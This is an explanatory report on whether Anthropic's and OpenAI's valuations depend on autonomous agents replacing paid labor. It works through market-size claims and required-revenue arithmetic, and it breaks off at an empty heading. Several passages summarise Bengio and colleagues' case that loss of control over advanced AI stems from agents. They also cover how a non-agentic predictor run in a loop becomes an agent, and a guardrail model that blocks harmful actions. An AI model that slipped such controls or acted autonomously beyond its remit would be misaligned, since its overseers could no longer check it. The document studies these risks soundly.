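# Do AI company valuations depend on autonomous agents replacing human labor?

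## What are investors buying, and what would an AI company without agents sell?

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are the best known of those that do little else. Both sell access to their models, both lose money, and investors value each at around a trillion dollars or more. A common explanation for these valuations is that the companies will sell autonomous agents to do work that employers now pay people to do. Autonomous agents are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act on software or the world without a person approving each step.

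The explanation for AI company valuations matters for safety as well as finance. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger of losing control over advanced AI comes mostly from agents. It proposes building non-agentic AI instead, which would return answers, explanations or probabilities but take no actions of its own. If only agents can earn the returns investors are paying for, non-agentic AI would be hard to fund, and developers that have already taken the money may be unable to switch to it.

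### What a valuation measures

A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, and nobody has to pay that total. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic set a price of $83 a share for its initial public offering (IPO), the sale that put its shares on a stock exchange. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), which implies about 18 billion shares. The public bought 1.127 billion of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), so the sale of roughly 6% of the company determined the valuation of the whole.

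A basic share count includes only the shares that exist today. A fully diluted count adds the shares a company has promised, for instance to employees who hold stock options or to lenders whose loans convert into stock. The choice can change a valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* derives both figures from the same prospectus, before the final pricing. The $1.5 trillion figure is fully diluted, which is the better basis for asking how much the company must eventually earn, because every promised share is a claim on the same future profits.

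Prices also move for reasons that have little to do with investors' views of agents. Anthropic's shares rose from roughly $82 in late November to above $110 on 1 December, EconoTimes reported, taking its market value from about $1.5 trillion to about $2 trillion in a week. Stock indexes for very large companies were adding Anthropic around that time, and funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it. Those purchases may explain some of the increase.

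OpenAI has no listed shares, so its valuation comes from what investors pay for new stock in private funding rounds. Its last completed round raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to AiSeek's news summary *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). OpenAI proposed the $1.25 trillion valuation for a later round, which was still open in early November. HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI had by then cut the sum it wanted from about $30 billion to at most $20 billion and had secured about $11 billion. The $1.25 trillion was therefore still partly an asking price. The two outlets disagree on whether it includes the new money, but that matters less, since $20 billion is under 2% of the total.

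Revenue figures need similar care, because recognized revenue and run-rate revenue are far apart for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Recognized revenue is what accounting rules allow a company to count for a period because it has delivered the service. Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent period, usually one month, scaled up to a full year. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic recognized $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026. It recognized another $17 billion in the third quarter, which brought recognized revenue for the twelve months to the end of September to only about $35 billion. Its run rate at the end of October was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The IPO price was therefore 19 times run-rate revenue or 42 times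 recognized revenue. The lower multiple holds only if October's customers keep spending at the same pace.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, belongs in the comparison because it also develops the Grok models. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that its AI segment brought in $7.56 billion of its $14.6 billion third-quarter revenue. SpaceX leases computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so some of its AI revenue is a cost to other AI developers. Gerut's figures also imply a market value of roughly $1.8 trillion in October. She valued a gift of one share to each of 72 million American children at about $10.5 billion, or $146 a share, and a profit of $4.4 billion at 35 cents a share implies about 12.6 billion shares.

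| Company | Valuation | Date and kind of price | Recognized revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Run-rate revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $1.5 trillion, fully diluted | 18 November 2026, IPO price of $83 | $17 billion | about $81 billion, end of October | Oreskovic; EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | about $2 trillion (calculated) | 1 December 2026, market price above $110 | as above | as above | EconoTimes |
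| OpenAI | $852 billion | March 2026, last completed round | – | – | AiSeek |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | early November 2026, round still open | $10 billion | about $50 billion, end of November | HedgeCo.Net; EconoTimes |
| SpaceX, including rockets and satellites | about $1.8 trillion (calculated) | October 2026, market price | $14.6 billion, of which AI $7.56 billion | AI segment about $30 billion (quarter times four) | Gerut |

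The table omits Google and Meta because their share prices mostly reflect search, advertising and social media. The remaining rows are only loosely comparable, and EconoTimes warns that accounting differences limit any comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI. Even so, OpenAI's pricing looks odd. It sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times run-rate revenue, after its run rate had been flat for two months. That was a higher multiple than Anthropic got at its IPO, and some investors responded by cutting their planned investments.

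### From answering a question to working alone

None of these revenue figures separates agents from everything else, and the line between them is blurry. Agency comes in degrees, and Bengio and colleagues break it into three properties. Affordances are the actions open to a system: a person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant and still has almost none. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. For commercial products, the property that varies most visibly is the first, together with how often a person checks. That gives a rough scale:

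1. Answering. A person asks, the system returns text or a probability, and the person does whatever comes next.
2. Looking things up. The system runs its own searches and calculations before it answers, but changes nothing outside itself.
3. Proposing. The system drafts an action, such as an edit to a file, and a person approves each one before it happens.
4. Acting within limits. The system takes many steps unapproved inside a confined space, such as a copy of a company's code, and a person reviews the result.
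5. Working alone. A person sets a goal, and the system plans and acts on live software for hours before anyone looks.

Products at the last two levels are autonomous agents. A service that only answers questions is clearly not an agent, but much of what companies sell is hard to classify.

A count of "non-agentic revenue" can include AI-written research reports or leave them out, depending on whether it is based on what the buyer gets or how the system works. The customer asks a broad question and gets an answer several pages long. To write it, the system reads dozens of web pages, choosing each search based on the results of the last, without anyone approving the steps. This counts as looking things up if the system can only fetch pages, but a system that controls a full web browser can also fill in forms and send messages. Bengio and colleagues point out that internet access greatly widens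 what a system can influence.

Coding assistants are harder still to classify, because one product can span the whole scale. The same assistant may explain a function, suggest an edit for approval, or rewrite a program and run its tests overnight. The difference is a permission setting, which the customer often controls. Even when approval is required, it can become a formality if a programmer repeatedly clicks "accept" without reading the edits. A developer's total coding revenue is therefore weak evidence of how much of that revenue depends on autonomy.

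The most important case for a company without agents is a predictor that a customer runs in a loop. The customer asks the system what an agent pursuing some goal would do next, has an ordinary program carry out the answer, feeds in the result, and asks again. The company would still be selling only answers, but Bengio and colleagues note that a user could turn the non-agentic system they propose into an agent this way, on purpose or by accident. Their remedy is to have a second copy of the system screen questions and answers, and to withhold any answer whose estimated probability of harm passes a threshold. They add that technical measures are not enough and that laws are also needed. Screening for harm would not stop a customer from building a harmless agent to process invoices, though, so a company selling only predictions could still earn considerable revenue from agents its customers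 build.

### The design of Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues call their proposal Scientist AI, and Yoshua Bengio has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue it. The design has two parts. The first, a world model, takes in observations and generates theories that could explain them, stated as causes and effects. Each theory gets a weight that depends on how well it predicts the observations and on how short it is, since a theory's starting probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. The second part, an inference machine, takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability that Y is right. It does so by averaging over the theories T:

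P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | data)

Suppose two theories explain a drug's trial results equally well, but one takes three more bits to state. If each extra bit halves a theory's starting probability, the shorter theory gets a weight of 8/9 and the longer one 1/9. If the drug has a 90% chance of working in a new group of patients under the shorter theory and a 10% chance under the longer one, the system's estimate is about 81%. A model that used only the best theory would estimate 90%. Avoiding this overconfidence is a main reason to weigh both theories, especially when the less likely one predicts harm.

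Nobody can add up every possible theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the sum. When Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025, the methods for this had worked only for specialized theories short enough for small networks to generate. It was an open question whether the methods would scale to anything like a frontier model.

The design keeps such a system from being an agent mostly by leaving out features an agent needs. The inference machine carries nothing over from one question to the next, so it has nowhere to keep a goal. Its training has a single best solution, the correct probability, so it has no freedom to pick an answer for its effect on the world. Some forecasts could still make themselves come true, such as an election prediction that sways voters. The proposed remedy is to ask what would happen in a world where the system does not exist.

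Based on the uses Bengio and colleagues list, a company built on this design could sell scientists explanations and help in choosing experiments, and sell AI researchers a tool for building more capable systems safely. It could also sell a guardrail, a separate model that estimates whether another system's proposed action is harmful and can block it. The guardrail is the closest to being a product, since a first version needs only further training of an existing frontier model, whereas the full design requires training a new one from scratch. It would also leave the company most dependent on agents, because its customers would be the businesses that run them.

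### The argument in four premises

The claim that investors' money commits developers to building agents breaks down into four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. Investors who pay present prices are counting on more revenue than ordinary software could bring in.
2. That revenue must come from wages, as money that buyers would otherwise have paid people to do the same work.
3. Only systems that act can earn it.
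4. A developer that has taken the money cannot turn back.

High share prices are weak evidence that investors think AI is likely to replace human labor, because a share price averages over possible futures, including unlikely ones. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would be worth on the order of 10 quadrillion dollars today, about 5,000 times Anthropic's value on 1 December. An investor who took the estimate seriously could justify much of an AI company's price with a very small chance of owning a very small part of that sum, while expecting a fairly ordinary software company in most other cases.

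Premise two can fail if the money comes from somewhere other than payrolls, such as advertising, existing software budgets, or discoveries that no number of employees would have made. Premise three looks strongest for jobs that consist of taking actions, such as driving or processing claims, and weaker for jobs where a good answer lets one person do the work of two. Even where the system must act, it need not be a general agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that narrow agents, such as ones that only drive cars, might be safe enough to operate, and a driverless taxi still replaces a paid driver.

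Anthropic's legal documents contain evidence both for and against the fourth premise. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company formed by its founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and that a separate trust can elect most of the board. People who bought at $83 got a claim on profits and very little say over products. But Anthropic has signed some $900 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, which it has to pay for regardless of how anyone votes.

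The first three premises would be enough to show that a company without agents could not justify the same prices. The fourth is needed only to show that existing developers cannot change course. Even if the whole argument fails, developers may still build agents because agents pay better. Bengio and colleagues rely on this weaker point when they write that competition between companies and countries selects for more autonomous AI. A company that builds agents only because they pay better can change course if a regulator or a better product changes that incentive, which is much harder for a company that has already committed to building them.

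## How do companies turn the world's wages into a market size?

The idea that AI revenue will come out of wages shows most clearly in the market sizes that companies present to investors. This figure, called the total addressable market, is the yearly revenue a seller would have if it won every possible customer. Companies often publish an estimate when they list their shares, and a software company would normally base it on what customers already spend on similar software. In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic had started from a much larger base and was likely to tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion a year.

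### Counting work instead of software

The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* cites people familiar with Anthropic's plans, who told the *Journal* that the company had looked at the full scope of work AI models could complete. Alex Brunicki, co-founder of the investment firm Backed VC, explained the reasoning to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market' is worth $30 trillion*. If Claude can write a program from start to finish, it replaces the programmer's work, so its market is whatever employers pay for that work. Doing the same calculation for lawyers, accountants, engineers and outsourced office staff gives a total far larger than any software budget.

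The result is an upper limit on labor-replacement revenue, meaning money paid to an AI seller for work the buyer would otherwise have paid people to do. Revenue could reach that limit only if AI did all of the work and cost as much as the people, and at that price employers would save nothing by switching.

SpaceX had claimed a market of $28.5 trillion in its May prospectus, but it seems to have built the figure differently. AI makes up $26.5 trillion of it, which Fortune (2026) breaks down into $22.7 trillion for enterprise applications, $2.4 trillion for AI infrastructure, $760 billion for consumer subscriptions and $600 billion for digital advertising. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, traced the $22.7 trillion to a measure of the global digital economy. Economic output includes profits as well as pay, so the $22.7 trillion is not strictly a count of wages. The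 total probably also counts some money twice, because SpaceX lists both applications and infrastructure, and a business that pays for an AI application indirectly pays for the computing behind it.

The $870 billion market for satellite broadband, one of the smaller items in SpaceX's market estimate, shows how easily such numbers grow. Cape Fear Advisors could reproduce the figure by assuming that all 1.75 billion households outside China and Russia would pay $42 a month. The $870 billion is about twice what the research firm Omdia, one of SpaceX's cited sources, expects the world to spend on all fixed broadband, including cable and fiber, in 2030.

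### Where the labor thesis came from

Venture investors made the argument years before Anthropic's bankers did. Sarah Tavel, then a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, advised AI startups in a 2023 essay to "sell work, not software". For example, a startup would charge for a finished legal demand letter rather than for a program that helps a lawyer write one. Software companies usually charge for each employee who uses the product, so a tool that lets ten lawyers do the work of twenty can halve the number of licenses its customers buy. Charging for the work avoids that problem and lets the seller compare its price with a salary.

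In 2024 Foundation Capital called the new model "service-as-software" and estimated the opportunity at $4.6 trillion, counting salaries and outsourced services. Sequoia Capital argued the same year that AI companies should measure themselves against the services market, which it put in the trillions, rather than the software market. One of its examples was Sierra, a startup that charges for each customer-service problem its AI resolves.

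Mechanize, a startup founded in 2025 to help automate all work, counted everyone's pay as its potential market. It estimated that workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. The worldwide total includes the pay of plumbers and nurses, whose jobs a language model cannot do without a body. Anthropic's reported $30 trillion is about half that total, which is a large but not obviously wrong guess at what the world pays for work done mostly on a computer.

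By 2026 the thesis had reached writing for ordinary shareholders. Trefis' *Anthropic At $1 Trillion May Actually Be Cheap* (2026) argues that analysts are wrong to compare AI with the $1 trillion software market. When a hospital uses Claude to process insurance claims, the article argues, the right comparison is the cost of the staff who used to process them. Trefis supports this with an older McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year in productivity. But that estimate covers the value AI would create for everyone, including its users, and even the top of the range is about a seventh of $30 trillion.

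### How large is $30 trillion?

Nolan reported that Fred Hickey, who edits the investment newsletter *The High-Tech Strategist*, called the claim absurd because the whole US economy produces only $32.5 trillion a year. The comparison is slightly unfair because Anthropic also sells abroad. Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) allows for SpaceX's foreign sales by comparing the company's figure with world output of nearly $111 trillion. Nolan puts world output at $120 trillion, which makes Anthropic's claimed market about a quarter of the total.

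The market estimate looks even less plausible when compared with actual sales. The Next Web notes that 191 listed US technology companies had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year, less than a twelfth of the market Anthropic reportedly described. The analyst Ben Bajarin put spending on business software at almost $1.5 trillion a year outside China, as quoted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026).

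| Yearly amount | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP | $111 trillion to $120 trillion | Axios; Nolan |
| World wages | about $60 trillion | Mechanize |
| US GDP | $32.5 trillion | Hickey, quoted by Nolan |
| Anthropic's reported market | more than $30 trillion | The Next Web |
| SpaceX's claimed market | $28.5 trillion | Fortune |
| Revenue of 191 listed US technology companies | $2.4 trillion | The Next Web |
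| Business software spending outside China | almost $1.5 trillion | Bajarin, quoted by Fried |

Anthropic's run-rate revenue of about $81 billion is roughly 5% of what businesses now spend on software, so the company could grow several times over without drawing on money now spent on wages. But revenue of $1 trillion would equal two thirds of what businesses outside China now spend on software, and software budgets would have to grow enormously to supply it.

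There is little sign that the $30 trillion figure appears in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October. The opening pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe the offering and the voting rights without giving a market size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists ten takeaways from a close reading, none of which is a market size. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, use the same filing to attack the company's valuation but never mention a $30 trillion market, which would have been an easy target. This is weak evidence, because the filing runs to 416 pages, but it seems safest to treat the figure as a reported sales pitch with no settled public wording, not as a claim Anthropic has made in a legal document. SpaceX, by contrast, put its number in a legal document and called it "the largest actionable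 TAM in human history".

### From wages to revenue

Most of the distance between a wage bill and an AI company's sales comes from a few fractions that a market-size figure leaves out:

Revenue = wages × share of work automatable × share adopted × price as a fraction of the wage × market share

If AI can do 30% of the work behind the $30 trillion, that work accounts for $9 trillion of wages. If employers hand over 30% of it, AI replaces $2.7 trillion of wages. If AI costs 20% of what the people cost, AI sellers collect $540 billion in total, and a company with a quarter of the market collects $135 billion. These percentages are only illustrative, and none is especially pessimistic, but together they remove more than 99.5% of the starting figure.

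The result depends heavily on price. If AI costs 5% of the wage instead of 20%, the same company collects about $34 billion, less than half of Anthropic's present run rate. A lower price should persuade more employers to switch, but in this example extra adoption cannot make up the loss, because the price falls by a factor of four and adoption can rise only from 30% to 100%, a factor of about 3.3.

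| Case | Automatable | Adopted | Price as share of wage | Market share | Seller's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30% | 30% | 20% | 25% | $135 billion |
| Lower price | 30% | 30% | 5% | 25% | $34 billion |
| Lower price, everyone adopts | 30% | 100% | 5% | 25% | $113 billion |
| One route to $1 trillion | 60% | 60% | 25% | 37% | $1 trillion |

The last row shows what it would take to earn $1 trillion from wages alone. AI would have to do over a third of all the work counted, at a quarter of the present cost, and one company would have to keep more than a third of the market against several well-funded rivals. This is possible, but only if every fraction is high at once.

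Autonomy mostly affects the automatable share. Brunicki's version of the argument depends on AI doing the work from end to end, because an employer who needs a person to act on the AI's answers still has to pay that person. A system that only answers questions might save half of someone's time, so the seller could compete for only half the wage.

The formula also treats the wage bill as fixed, but automation would change it. If software can review a contract for $20, few clients will keep paying a lawyer $500 to do it, so the wages used to estimate the maximum market size would fall. But people also buy more of things that get cheaper. A small business that would never have hired a programmer might pay for a dozen custom programs, and an estimate based on present wages leaves out that spending. The market could therefore be larger than the formula implies, though this extra revenue wouldn't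 come from replacing anyone.

### Why competition lowers the price

The price of automated work has an upper and a lower limit. A buyer will not pay more than the wage saved, less the cost of checking the AI's output. A seller cannot charge less than the cost of computing for long. Suppose a lawyer costs $500 to review a contract, checking an AI's review costs $50, and the computing costs $5. A seller with no rivals could charge almost $450. A second company with an equally good model would take the customers by charging $300, the first would cut its price to $200, and the cuts could continue until the price just covered computing and model development. The work would be worth as much as before, but clients would keep most of the value.

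How far this goes depends on how different the sellers' models are. Brunicki told Nolan that Anthropic's share could come under pressure as companies adopt industry-specific models built on cheaper open-source systems. This had begun by the autumn. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, a blog post on the prospectus, the New York University finance professor Aswath Damodaran (2026) reports that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, partly because OpenAI gained market share and some businesses moved to cheaper open-source models. A shortage of computing capacity also held the company back.

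Damodaran expects the pressure to be uneven. His August slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), divide AI into a mass market of basic tools, where costs should fall, and a premium market that includes replacements for highly paid workers. Costs are harder to cut in the premium market because each improvement needs more computing. That gives sellers a reason to target highly paid work, but the cost of computing, which sets a lower limit on price, may stay high for the most capable agents.

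Sometimes an agent costs more than the person it would replace. ION Analytics argues that a Claude-powered agent can produce a banker's pitch deck very quickly, but that paying a person is arguably still far cheaper once you include the cost of checking the agent's deck for invented facts. In that case, the work can technically be automated but brings AI companies no revenue. ION Analytics also concedes that a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic might look almost cheap if agents did automate all white-collar services and the business software industry.

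### The big market delusion

Damodaran is the best-known critic of these market sizes. According to The Next Web, he told the *Journal* before SpaceX listed that the AI part of SpaceX's market estimate was "reaching the end of what's plausible and pushing beyond". In his August slides, he called a $22 trillion market for AI "fiction" and the total addressable market a "gaming tool" for founders, venture capitalists and bankers.

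Damodaran's more interesting objection concerns how investors price a whole industry. In *The Big Market Delusion* (2020), he and Bradford Cornell argue that a large new market attracts overconfident founders and investors, who each price their own company as though it will be one of the winners. Each valuation can look reasonable on its own, and the mistake is visible only in the total, which requires more revenue than the market can hold. In online advertising, one of their cases, the revenue implied by companies' share prices added up to more than the market seemed likely to provide. Elsewhere, Damodaran lists the habits that produce this result, including "blindness to competition" and a focus on growth at the expense of the business model.

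Suppose investors price five AI developers on the assumption that each will win 40% of the $540 billion market in the worked example. A good analyst could defend each $216 billion forecast, but together they come to $1.08 trillion, twice the size of the market. The error is harder to notice if the market is claimed to be $30 trillion, because the five forecasts total less than 4% of that.

However, high prices for several rivals at once do not prove a delusion. If five companies each have a one-in-five chance of winning a market that will make its winner worth $5 trillion, paying $1 trillion for each is consistent, ignoring discounts for time and risk. Four of the five prices will later look too high. The delusion requires investors to assign the companies chances of winning that add up to more than 100%. Nobody publishes those estimates, so suspicions of a delusion are hard to confirm.

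The dot-com boom is the usual comparison. Nolan notes that in October 1999, 199 internet stocks were worth $450 billion on sales of $21 billion, or about 21 times sales. Anthropic's IPO valued it at 19 times run-rate revenue, which is uncomfortably close. But its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of a year earlier, and a company growing that fast can justify a high multiple if it keeps growing for even a couple more years.

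### What professional investors do with the number

Brunicki replies to the critics that serious investors never use the $30 trillion figure. They build cash-flow models, which forecast a company's income year by year from its present markets, contracts and planned products, and work out what that income is worth today. They read the market size as something like a mission statement, though small investors are more likely to take it literally.

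Investors' pricing of Anthropic mostly fits this account. The company has projected revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to The Next Web, and Euronext reports that investors were valuing it at a multiple of revenue that far ahead. The IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion is about 7.5 times the top of that forecast. Because the forecast is less than 1% of $30 trillion, an investor could reject the market-size claim and still accept the valuation.

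Two months after dismissing a $22 trillion AI market as fiction, Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). He assumed that its revenue would approach $1 trillion by 2036, with a best case of $1.5 trillion and a worst case of $200 billion. Bernstein and Cummings reach a similar scale by working backward from a $2 trillion price, which they calculate requires $519 billion in annual revenue by 2031.

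The reply is right about the $30 trillion, but it still relies on a guess about the market's size. Damodaran writes that Anthropic's value depends on how big the market for AI becomes and how much of it the company takes, and his best case is more than seven times his worst. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, objects that the calculations in such models can be impeccable, but the inputs matter far more. This seems right for any company whose price depends on revenue ten years away. An advantage of a cash-flow model over a slide with a very large number on it is that people can see the guess and argue about it. The labor thesis can still enter the model through the revenue assumed for its last years.

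### What happened to Uber's $6 trillion

Inflated market sizes were common in 2019. The office-rental company WeWork cited $3 trillion in an offering it then abandoned. Uber claimed $6 trillion by valuing all the miles people travel by private car and public transport. People drove most of those miles in their own cars and paid no one for the ride. Similarly, most of Anthropic's $30 trillion now goes to employees.

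Uber's revenue in 2018 was about $11 billion, or 0.19% of the $6 trillion market it claimed. By 2024 revenue had reached $44 billion, but only $25 billion came from rides, roughly 0.4% of that market. The rest came from food delivery and freight. Uber first earned a full-year operating profit in 2023. Its shares traded below the $45 offer price for most of their first eighteen months, but by the autumn of 2025 they were worth about twice that.

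Uber's market size was therefore useless as a forecast, but people who bought the shares and held them still did reasonably well, because the price had never depended on Uber winning much of the $6 trillion. Uber listed at a valuation of about $82 billion, or 1.4% of its claimed market. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is 5% of the market it reportedly claimed. If the two companies eventually make similar profits on each dollar of sales, Anthropic has to win more than three times as large a share of its claimed market as Uber did to justify its valuation at listing.

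## How much revenue do present prices and compute contracts require?

Required revenue is the yearly revenue a company would need in the future for today's share price to give investors the return they want. An investor can calculate it from the share price without estimating the size of any market, using assumptions about the return, the waiting time, the profit margin and how highly the stock market will value profits by then.

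### From price to revenue

Suppose investors buy Anthropic at the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, hold for five years, and want a return of 10% a year, roughly what US shares have returned over the long run.

1. Grow the price at the required return. At 10% a year, $1.5 trillion becomes about $2.42 trillion, which is what the company must be worth in late 2031.
2. Divide by the price-earnings ratio, a company's value divided by its yearly profit. At a ratio of 25, Anthropic needs a yearly profit of about $97 billion.
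3. Divide by the profit margin, the share of revenue left after all costs and taxes. At 25%, Anthropic needs about $387 billion of yearly revenue.

As a formula:

Required revenue = price × (1 + return)^years ÷ (price-earnings ratio × profit margin)

Revenue of $387 billion is 4.8 times Anthropic's $81 billion run rate, so sales would have to grow about 37% a year for five years. But the run rate may overstate Anthropic's current annual revenue. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds a year of subscriptions at the current monthly rate, so one busy month raises the figure. Third-quarter revenue times four is $67.8 billion, and reaching $387 billion from there would take growth of about 42% a year over the same period.

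The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Required yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| None (starting case) | $387 billion |
| Return of 8%, or 15% | $353 billion, or $483 billion |
| Price-earnings ratio of 35, or 15 | $276 billion, or $644 billion |
| Profit margin of 35%, or 15% | $276 billion, or $644 billion |
| Wait of 3 years, or 10 years | $319 billion, or $622 billion |
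| Price of $2 trillion, as on 1 December | $515 billion |

The margin and the price-earnings ratio affect required revenue most, and they tend to move together. If competition forces prices down, Anthropic will earn less profit on each dollar of revenue, and investors will pay less for that profit because it looks riskier. With a margin of 15% and a ratio of 15, required revenue is $1.07 trillion. With a margin of 35% and a ratio of 35, it is $197 billion, about what Anthropic has projected for 2028. The same share price can therefore imply that Anthropic takes over a large part of the economy's office work, or only that it meets its own forecast and then stops growing. However, investors would hardly pay 35 times earnings for a company that had stopped growing.

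### Dilution and cash

The formula assumes that the number of shares stays fixed. If Anthropic issued 3% more shares each year, the company would have to be worth 16% more in 2031 than with a fixed share count for each share to return 10%. That raises required revenue to about $448 billion. Paying employees in stock would not dilute shareholders that quickly. Stock-based pay was $1.1 billion in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). At that rate, a year of stock-based pay would equal about 0.3% of the IPO valuation. Repeated share sales to pay for computing could dilute shareholders that quickly, although the company would have the cash from those sales.

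Required revenue also depends on how much cash the company earns or spends over the five years. If Anthropic still had $150 billion of unspent cash in 2031, investors would count it toward the $2.42 trillion, and required revenue would fall to about $363 billion. A company that loses money for most of the five years has to borrow or sell more shares, so its required revenue rises.

### A less generous version

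The price-earnings ratio of 25 is based on the assumption that Anthropic will still be growing quickly in 2031. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a June research note for the data firm PitchBook, assumes slower growth. He calculated how much free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and investment, would justify an earlier valuation of $965 billion if investors want a 12% annual return and cash flow grows 3% a year after 2030. Under those assumptions, the company is worth about 11 times the next year's free cash flow, because 1 ÷ (12% − 3%) is about 11.

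On those terms, a $965 billion valuation requires $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. Rolfes assumed that 30% to 35% of revenue would become free cash flow, so the company would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue. His starting valuation was about a third lower than the IPO valuation, but his answer is similar to the $387 billion above, mostly because he applied a much lower multiple. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, the company would need roughly $540 billion to $700 billion of revenue by 2030 under his method.

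Rolfes's version looks too strict, because a company that had just grown 40% a year would probably not slow to 3% at once. But it shows that $387 billion is not a cautious estimate. Rolfes noted that no software company of this size has sustained the growth that even his lower figure requires. His most optimistic scenario valued Anthropic at $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion, so the IPO price was already near the top of his range.

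### OpenAI has further to go

On the same assumptions, OpenAI's proposed valuation of $1.25 trillion requires about $322 billion of yearly revenue. That is 6.4 times its run rate of about $50 billion, so revenue would have to grow 45% a year for five years. The $852 billion valuation from March requires $220 billion.

The revenue a company needs to report also depends on its accounting. According to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), Anthropic counts the full amount when a cloud company sells access to Claude, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer paid $100 through a partner that kept $20, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and OpenAI $80. A $20 profit would then be a 20% margin for Anthropic and a 25% margin for OpenAI, so Anthropic would need more reported revenue to earn the same profit.

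The larger difference is in costs. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Revenue grew faster, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. The adjusted figures leave out stock-based pay, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter. With it included, OpenAI spent about $23.5 billion that quarter and took in $10 billion in revenue.

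At that pace, OpenAI's costs are about $94 billion a year and its revenue is $40 billion. To reach $322 billion in revenue with a 25% margin, it would have to multiply revenue by eight and costs by no more than 2.6. Software companies can sometimes do this because serving one more customer costs them very little, but an AI developer pays for computing every time a customer uses its product and must also keep training new models.

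### Can an AI developer earn a 25% margin?

Anthropic is much closer. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, citing the prospectus, that the company spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026. It had committed to most of that capacity in advance, so rising sales spread the cost over more revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters the prospectus covers.

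The improvement then partly reversed. Computing costs rose to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. Dina reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing at short notice, about half the quarter's total, at significantly higher prices than it pays under its long-term contracts. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Excluding stock-based pay and charitable contributions, Anthropic's operating margin fell from 19% to 15%.

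A 25% net margin still looks achievable. With US corporate tax at 21%, it requires a pre-tax profit of about 32 cents per dollar of revenue. If computing went back to 48 cents, everything else could cost at most 20 cents. Those other costs were about 33 cents in the third quarter, excluding a $2 billion donation charge, but most of that was for staff and other expenses that need not grow as fast as sales.

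Long-term margins are hard to predict from present accounts because they depend on how long developers must keep building better models to compete. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers' requests cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Total computing costs were 55 cents per dollar, and the other 40 cents or so presumably went into developing new models. A developer could cut that spending, its largest cost, at any time and be very profitable until rivals released something better, but it may never be able to do so and stay competitive.

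### What Anthropic has promised to pay

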